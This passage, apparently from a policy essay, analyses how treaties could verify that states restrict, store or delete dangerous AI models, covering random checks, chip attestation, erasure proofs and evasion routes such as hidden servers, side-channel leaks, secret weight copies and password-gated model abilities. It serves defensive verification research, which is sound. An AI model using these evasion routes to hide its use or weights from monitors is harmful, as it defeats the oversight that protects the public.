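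If an operator ran the forbidden model and recorded its answers as a permitted model's, it would fail any check that included one of those answers. If a fraction p of the work is forbidden, n random checks will catch at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a site with 100,000 chips, assuming that every check on forbidden work exposes it.

| Secret use of the model | Share of the site's work | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
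|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 chips | 1% | 299 |
| 80 chips (ten copies) | 0.08% | About 3,700 |
| 8 chips (one copy) | 0.008% | About 37,000 |
| One copy, busy 1% of the time | 0.00008% | About 3.7 million |

Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At a million checks a day, it would probably catch even the use in the last row within four days. Random checks are therefore far better than power meters at finding a small team, as long as the team's questions and answers pass through a tap.

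A determined operator would try to get the answers out some other way, such as through faint radio signals or tiny changes in the building's power supply. Cankaya thinks that keeping such leaks below a kilobit per second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. That may be enough to prevent use by thousands of people. But an English word takes about 50 bits, so a kilobit per second carries 20 words a second, or 1.7 million a day. Even ten bits per second would carry 17,000 words a day, which is ample for laboratory instructions. A treaty concerned with biological weapons would therefore need much better shielding than one concerned only with mass use. It would also need guards to stop anyone inside the building from reading the answers off a screen.

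The checks might also come too late, because a team keeps the answers it received before the verifier caught it. Some states may insist on a delay before inspectors can examine recent work, to protect their secrets. The system would then work mainly as a deterrent. Cankaya argues that a state will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught exceeds what it expects to gain. A state that cheats repeatedly would have to evade detection every time.

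But deterrence is weaker if a state can plausibly blame a mismatch on a fault. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory and cause a mismatch in a data centre that is complying with the treaty. The verifier could not treat every mismatch as a violation without the treaty soon collapsing, or accept every excuse without the checks losing their deterrent effect. The parties would have to measure how often such faults occur and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

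### A list of permitted models

The treaty would have to list the models that operators may run and forbid all others, because a verifier who searched only for the forbidden model's hash, or digital fingerprint, could miss it. An operator could change one of the trillion numbers in the weights, which would give the file a new hash and leave the model just as dangerous.

Harack and colleagues suggest that such a rule could restrict or ban any model with an unknown fingerprint. They also describe ways to show that a machine has only ever loaded identified models into its memory. In Cankaya's design, the list also covers models that a company uses only internally. This matters because anyone using the model secretly would not offer it to customers.

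A ban on running listed models is easier to enforce than a ban on using AI for weapons. A computer can check whether a model is on the list, but enforcing a ban on weapons use requires judging the user's purpose, because medical researchers and weapon-makers may ask the same questions. A state that wants a verifiable agreement therefore has a reason to prefer a complete ban on the dangerous model to a promise to use it only for good purposes.

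The operator could still try to get a disguised version onto the list, for instance by training the model further and presenting it as new. The verifier would have to test every candidate for the same dangerous skill. Harack and colleagues mention models that show an ability only after the user enters a password, and a quick test could easily miss them. The list would also burden everyone who downloads and adapts open-weight models. Harack and colleagues doubt that governments would find it practical or desirable to ban every unknown model, given how widely people use them.

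### Chips that certify what they ran

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software can record which model the chip ran and on what data, and the chip can sign the record with a secret key stored in its hardware. The verifier then checks the signature, a process called attestation. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

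A stricter version would add a lock that slows or stops the chip unless it regularly receives a new licence, which the verifier would issue only if the records were in order. This could eventually disable even a hidden server, as long as its chips were made with the lock and nobody had removed it.

Researchers disagree about how far a verifier could trust existing chips. Harack and colleagues, the most hopeful, see a chance to cover a significant share of the world's AI computing quickly because some leading chips already have confidential computing. They still want more research on whether it can resist very sophisticated attacks. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

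Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect the security features of current and next-generation AI chips to fall short. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after they make the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

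Cankaya would largely abandon the search for advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore trusts only its own computers and compares their results with those from the other side's computers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same idea to the network tap.

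The sceptics have the stronger argument in this case. The state owns the chips and can practise attacks in private on identical ones. An attack in which a technician must open each chip by hand would be impractical for a training run on 100,000 chips, but quite practical for a server with eight.

A compromise is to attach a separate secure processor to each existing AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with what the operator has declared. This avoids relying on the AI chip's own security, but both sides would have to trust the added processor.

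### When these methods could be ready

| Method | What inspectors or operators must install | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | A register of chips, and security cameras at data centres | Immediately, given physical access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Accounting for work by power use | Sensors on chips or racks, and separate trusted computers | After substantial further research (Baker and colleagues) |
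| Random checks and a list of permitted models | Network taps, shielding and a sealed or neutral checking facility | Devices in perhaps several months (Harack and colleagues); a target of weeks or months (Cankaya) |
| Secure processor beside each chip | The processor and a tamper-proof enclosure | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Attestation by existing chips | Little new hardware where chips already have the feature | Available on some chips now, but of disputed security |
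| Attestation by new chips | Newly designed chips in place of old ones | Several years (Harack and colleagues) |

Most of these estimates assume that governments make a serious effort. Cankaya's figure of weeks or months is a requirement that the design must meet, and it doesn't include the research still needed to finish the design. For example, as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has built a fixed-circuit version of the device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing if they introduced the rules immediately, but probably could after five years of serious work.

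Five years from now, competitors will probably have long since matched any model that a trial this month shows is too dangerous. The verification methods are more useful for a future dangerous model, but only if governments start building them before they know which model it will be.

Until then, a verifier would have to rely mostly on inspections, spies and people willing to talk. Baker and colleagues recommend formal whistleblower programmes and regular interviews with staff, which need little new technology. Such programmes and interviews work best when many people know the secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 to Llama 3. But a state could run an already trained model on one server with a few carefully chosen technicians, so Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would reliably expose small-scale use.

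### Eight chips outside the system

The technical checks work only on chips that the verifier can monitor. Harack and colleagues state that their methods for controlling the use of models prove nothing about computers outside the system. A state that wanted to keep using the forbidden model would run it on a server elsewhere rather than in a data centre monitored by foreign sensors.

Keeping eight chips off the register would not be hard. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023 alone. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of 4 million chips, the missing 4,000 could run 500 copies of the model. Broken chips, lost paperwork and sales from before the treaty could easily explain a gap of that size. Harack and colleagues also say that the most powerful gaming chips, which people buy in ordinary shops, are nearly as capable as specialised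 AI chips.

The verifier could lower the threshold and try to register smaller clusters, but it would then have to inspect universities, hospitals and small companies. Baker and colleagues left small-scale computing out of their proposals partly for this reason. Even a very intrusive system would probably miss a few servers, which is all a weapons team needs.

### Use on a large scale

A government that wants to use a dangerous model to overtake its rivals needs far more than one server. Ten thousand chips could run 1,250 copies of the model in the earlier example and produce 1.5 million tokens a second. If each automated researcher used 100 tokens a second (an invented figure), that would be enough for 15,000 researchers working day and night. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect this kind of use, and a verifier would have a good chance of finding it.

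In a monitored site with 100,000 chips, such a project would make up a tenth of the work, and 29 random checks would probably catch it. Even power readings might reveal it under the strictest conditions, because its 10% share is larger than the 5.9% that Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out. Moving the project to a secret site would mean diverting 10,000 chips, building somewhere to house them and supplying more than 10 megawatts of power. More people would know about it, and it would have to stay secret for months.

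This makes an agreement more attractive to a government whose main fear is that a rival will use a forbidden model to automate its AI research. Such a government could tolerate a little undetected cheating, since eight chips would not give the rival a decisive lead. The verifier would still have to monitor most of the world's AI chips, but it would not have to find every one.

A government that fears biological weapons has more reason to worry, but how much depends on the model. If the model mainly helps novices, secret use by a state matters little. The greatest danger then comes from public access, and anyone can check whether the model is publicly available. A model above CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons, could be valuable to a state weapons programme, and one server might be enough to run it. No current method could reliably show that a state with a usable copy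 of the weights was not running such a model.

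## Whether another country could confirm secure storage or deletion

If a verifier can't check how a state uses a dangerous model, it might instead try to confirm that the state has destroyed the weights or locked them away, since a state can't secretly run a model it no longer has. Confirming this is fairly easy for declared copies, which the holder has reported to the verifier. Inspectors can examine the drives on site and watch a machine shred them.

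Nobody can confirm that undeclared copies have been securely stored or deleted. The weights of a large model fit on one or two ordinary drives, and a drive in a desk drawer uses no power and looks like any other. Inspectors who search a hundred buildings without finding a copy still know almost nothing about whether the next building contains one.

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 30% chance that the other state has kept a secret copy. If its inspectors would find such a copy 90% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 4%. If they would find it only 5% of the time, which seems optimistic for a copy on a single drive, the chance falls only to about 29%.

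Even a declared copy needs checking, because a dishonest host could hand over a terabyte of random numbers and keep the real weights. Inspectors could compare the file's hash with one the developer had registered before anyone wanted the model destroyed. Without such a record, they could run the file on sealed computers and compare its answers with those the public product used to give.

### Proving that a machine is empty

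Shredding works well for drives, but the owner of an expensive AI server will want to keep the machine. A method called a proof of secure erasure can show that a machine has erased its memory. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed it for small devices, such as industrial sensors, that malicious software might have infected. The method relies on the fact that a full memory has no room for anything else.

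1. The verifier finds out from a trusted source exactly how much data the device can store.
2. It sends that amount of random data, and the device writes it over everything in its memory.
3. The device sends the data back.
4. The verifier compares the two versions. If every bit matches, nothing older can remain, because the device can't compress random data to make room.

The only exception is a small read-only memory containing the programs that receive and return the data.

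The proof holds however clever the cheat is, but only under certain assumptions. The device's memory must be the size the verifier thinks it is, and the hardware must be unaltered. A cheat who had secretly added a memory chip would pass the test with the old data intact. The device must also get no outside help during the test. Otherwise it could send the random data to a second machine and fetch it back when the verifier asked for it.

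Later researchers made the method faster and less dependent on isolation. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs found a way in 2011 to avoid sending so much data. The verifier sends a short random number, which the device uses to calculate enough data to fill its own memory. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues dealt with outside help by having the verifier ask for random blocks of the data and time each reply. A distant helper would be too slow to answer, as would a device that had to recalculate a block it had discarded.

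Doing this in a data centre is much harder. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes early experiments on AI hardware and estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes. Including 15 terabytes of disk storage could bring the total to more than 24 hours. The operator would also have to wipe all the connected machines at the same time, because otherwise it could move the weights from one to another before the test. Network switches also have memory, which the researchers don't yet know how to wipe.

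Once the machines are full of known data, an inspector can check them by sampling relatively few locations. A one-terabyte model hidden in a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage takes up 0.2% of the space. An inspector who checked about 1,500 random locations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one where the expected data is missing.

But the test can't cover everything, because each server needs some software to carry it out. samdorey expects this to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped per server. At a site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, that could add up to about 12 terabytes. System software might fill most of that space, but a cheat would need only a twelfth of it to hide a one-terabyte model in pieces.

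Outside help is also harder to rule out, because the machines in a data centre are close together and have very fast connections. According to Cankaya, a server takes about 100 billionths of a second to read its own memory and 1,000 to 2,000 billionths to fetch data from another server. A verifier could in principle measure that difference, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing device on the network can do it. Physically disconnecting the machines would rule out outside help more reliably.

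Inspectors may be able to confirm a single deletion without a proof of erasure by switching off the servers and shredding every drive, since working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The proof would be more useful when machines have to be cleared repeatedly, for instance to check that permitted work had left no forbidden model behind. Neither approach can reveal a copy on a drive that somebody removed beforehand.

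### Records that have to start early

A verifier is more likely to know about every copy of a model if it has tracked them from the start. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, does this with nuclear material. Each site lists all its material, and inspectors check whether the amounts add up. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests a similar list of the hardware in each data centre. It rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

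Such accounts work for uranium because anyone who takes some leaves less behind. Copying weights leaves the original unchanged, so the accounts could balance even if someone had a secret copy elsewhere. A log of copies is useful only if it covers every way a copy could leave the building.

Cankaya suggests, as one possible treaty rule, that developers give an independent body a cryptographic hash of every checkpoint. The body would learn nothing about the contents but could later recognise the file. A developer could do this without a treaty, since each hash is only a few dozen bytes. The hashes would show which files the developer had reported, but they couldn't show that it had reported every file.

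Network taps could also help catch unreported copying. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world, to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of secret work over those cables. The site would still need guards and searches to stop someone from carrying out a drive.

Encryption could make even forgotten copies of the model unusable. Suppose the training system encrypts each checkpoint before saving it, and the host and the verifier each hold part of the key, so that neither can read the file alone. To delete the model, the verifier destroys its part of the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable.

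*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* lists a related option, in which secure hardware attached to AI chips would let weights leave only in encrypted form. Without such hardware, a chip normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone with access to the machine could copy them then. Shared keys would also give a foreign government a veto over a company's use of its own model. Few companies would accept that for a product on sale, but they might for backups and old checkpoints, perhaps with a neutral country holding the second part of the key.

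The log, the network taps and the encryption have to be in place before training produces anything worth copying. At the pace of the Active Site trial, published results would arrive about eight months after testers first got the finished model. A log started when the results came out would not show copies people had already made. Daley (2026) makes the same point about secret training runs in *Proving the Negative*, writing that monitors provide "information, not a warning" if they detect a run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

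Governments would therefore have to monitor every large training run, since they couldn't know in advance which model would turn out to be dangerous. That would be expensive, but without those early records, a state that really had deleted every copy would have no good way to prove it.

### Sealed storage, spies and people who talk

Joint storage is easier to arrange after a bad result. The host could put the encrypted drives in a vault with one lock for each government, and both governments could attach seals and watch through cameras. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on verifiably secure data centres, proposes cameras that reveal tampering and access controls that outsiders can check. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar approach for models in use, in which strong security keeps the weights inside one data centre and the verifier watches it closely.

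A state may agree to storage more readily than to deletion because it can get the model back if the agreement fails. This is also the main drawback for the verifier. Cameras would show the host breaking the seals, but the host could be running the model within hours. Only a shared key would prevent this, and only if the host had no readable copy elsewhere.

If a readable copy exists elsewhere, the verifier's best hope is that somebody reveals it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and note that they have strong precedents. But Baker and colleagues have doubts about exposing small-scale use, and those doubts apply even more strongly to a hidden copy, because one person can make it alone.

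Suppose each person who knows about a hidden copy has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year (an invented figure). If 200 people know, somebody will almost certainly talk within five years. If five people know, the chance is about 40%, and if only one does, it is less than 10%. A state could keep a copy for emergencies while telling very few people. To use the model for anything ambitious, it would have to involve more people, which would make the secret much harder to keep.

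Whistleblower programmes can start after a trial's results come out, but they would work better if they already existed. The engineers who handled the weights in the first months are the most likely to know about a secret copy, and some may have left by the time the results arrive. Intelligence agencies also need time to find sources inside a company or ministry.

### Inspecting the locks

If a state keeps the weights, other countries have good reason to care how well it protects them, since a terrorist group that stole the model could use it to attack anyone. But the governments most eager to inspect the defences may also be the most capable of stealing the weights. An inspector who learns where the cameras point and which employees hold the keys could give a spy agency much of what it needs for a theft. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as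 the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

A similar problem complicated talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides needed inspections, but inspectors might also spy. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

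Daley fears that AI agreements could fall into a vicious circle. A state that worries about spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves the other side with more doubts. Opponents of the agreement at home then use those doubts to demand stricter inspections, which makes the first state worry more. He expects AI to make this worse, because better analysis lets a rival learn more from the data it receives.

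To slow this down, he suggests having a panel that both sides trust test the monitoring system and publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but not its methods. A similar panel could test a vault. Its experts might try 20 times to steal the weights and report only how often they succeeded. If they failed every time, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. That would be reassuring about ordinary criminals, but less so about a state that can keep trying for years.

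The panel wouldn't need to go near the real weights. The host could fill a drive with random numbers, put it in an identical vault and let the experts try to steal the drive. They would still learn the vault's weaknesses, but the host could fix those before moving the real weights in.

Cankaya describes three ways a dishonest verifier might use monitoring equipment to steal the host's secrets. The verifier could send them out over the equipment's own cable, leak them through faint physical signals, or compromise the inspectors and guards. In Cankaya's design, the host gets a copy of everything the verifier's devices send and can check that it contains only what the two sides agreed. The host's own equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes any information hidden in its timing. Inspectors would come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

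A device rigged to fake faults could still leak one bit of information each time, so Cankaya would have the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate. One bit is a negligible share of a two-terabyte model, which has 16 trillion, but a much larger share of an encryption key, which typically has only 256. A spy agency that already had the encrypted file would need only the key. Encrypting the weights therefore makes deletion easier to verify but makes a small leak during an inspection more dangerous.

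### Chemical and nuclear disarmament

Countries have already verified the destruction of very large weapons stockpiles. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

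Syria's case shows how much a declaration can leave out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared and all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014. But in 2017 the Syrian government attacked civilians with sarin again (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

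OPCW inspectors had raised 26 issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven, according to *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They got much better access after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 its inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number at more than 70 and calls the original declaration a deliberate fraud.

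Syria's new government has cooperated closely. It had arranged 32 visits by inspectors by June, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and had handed over about 100,000 documents by October, according to Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes the first destruction of weapons there since 2014. But Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the OPCW learned of the location.

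South Africa is a more encouraging example. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them in secret around 1990 and told the world in 1993. IAEA inspectors had not seen the bombs taken apart, so they used the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it had made. They compared this with the uranium still in the country and found no sign that any was missing. They could do this partly because South Africa wanted to be believed and gave them wide access, but also because uranium is a physical material they could measure.

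A state that had deleted a model's weights would have nothing comparable to show. Weapons programmes also leave physical traces. In Syria, inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels and found a chemical agent and its breakdown product. A copied file leaves no such residue, and an empty drive doesn't show that no other drive holds a copy. Model weights are much more like South Africa's weapon designs than its uranium. South Africa destroyed many of the designs, but inspectors could not have proved that no engineer had kept a set.

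Hiding part of a stockpile also matters more with model weights than with chemical weapons. Syria kept some weapons back, but destroying the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared still greatly reduced what its government could do. A state that destroys 99 copies of a model and hides one can still do everything the model lets it do. Everyone else benefits because outside thieves have fewer places to steal the model from, but a government that fears the state itself gains very little from watching the 99 copies being destroyed.

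### What a verifier could see

Halting training early is easier to verify because there is no finished model to hide and, as Daley points out, a large training run can produce evidence before the model is complete. The verifier would still have to deal with checkpoints saved before the halt, which are as easy to copy as finished weights. But if the halt came early enough, a hidden checkpoint would be much less dangerous, and the state would need another large training run to finish the model.

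The table compares an early halt with the four late responses. The last column lists what governments would need to install before they knew whether a particular model was dangerous.

| Measure | What a verifier could observe | What it would miss | What must be in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding deployment | Whether the public can still use the model | Use by staff, the armed forces or selected customers | Almost nothing, though saved answers would help to recognise the model under a new name |
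| Weight security | Seals, cameras, access records and the results of agreed break-in tests | Earlier thefts, secret copies and weaknesses the host conceals | A registered hash of the weights, strong security from the start of training, and a testing panel both sides trust |
| Restricting internal use | Which models run on monitored chips | A small team using a server outside the system | A register of chips, devices on network cables and a list of permitted models |
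| Deletion | The destruction of declared copies and the wiping of declared machines | Undeclared copies, including any on unplugged drives | A log of copies from the start of training, monitored exits and, ideally, shared encryption keys |
| Early halt | Large training runs, from their use of chips and power | Small or widely scattered runs, research into cheaper training and hidden checkpoints | A register of chips and monitoring of large data centres before training begins |
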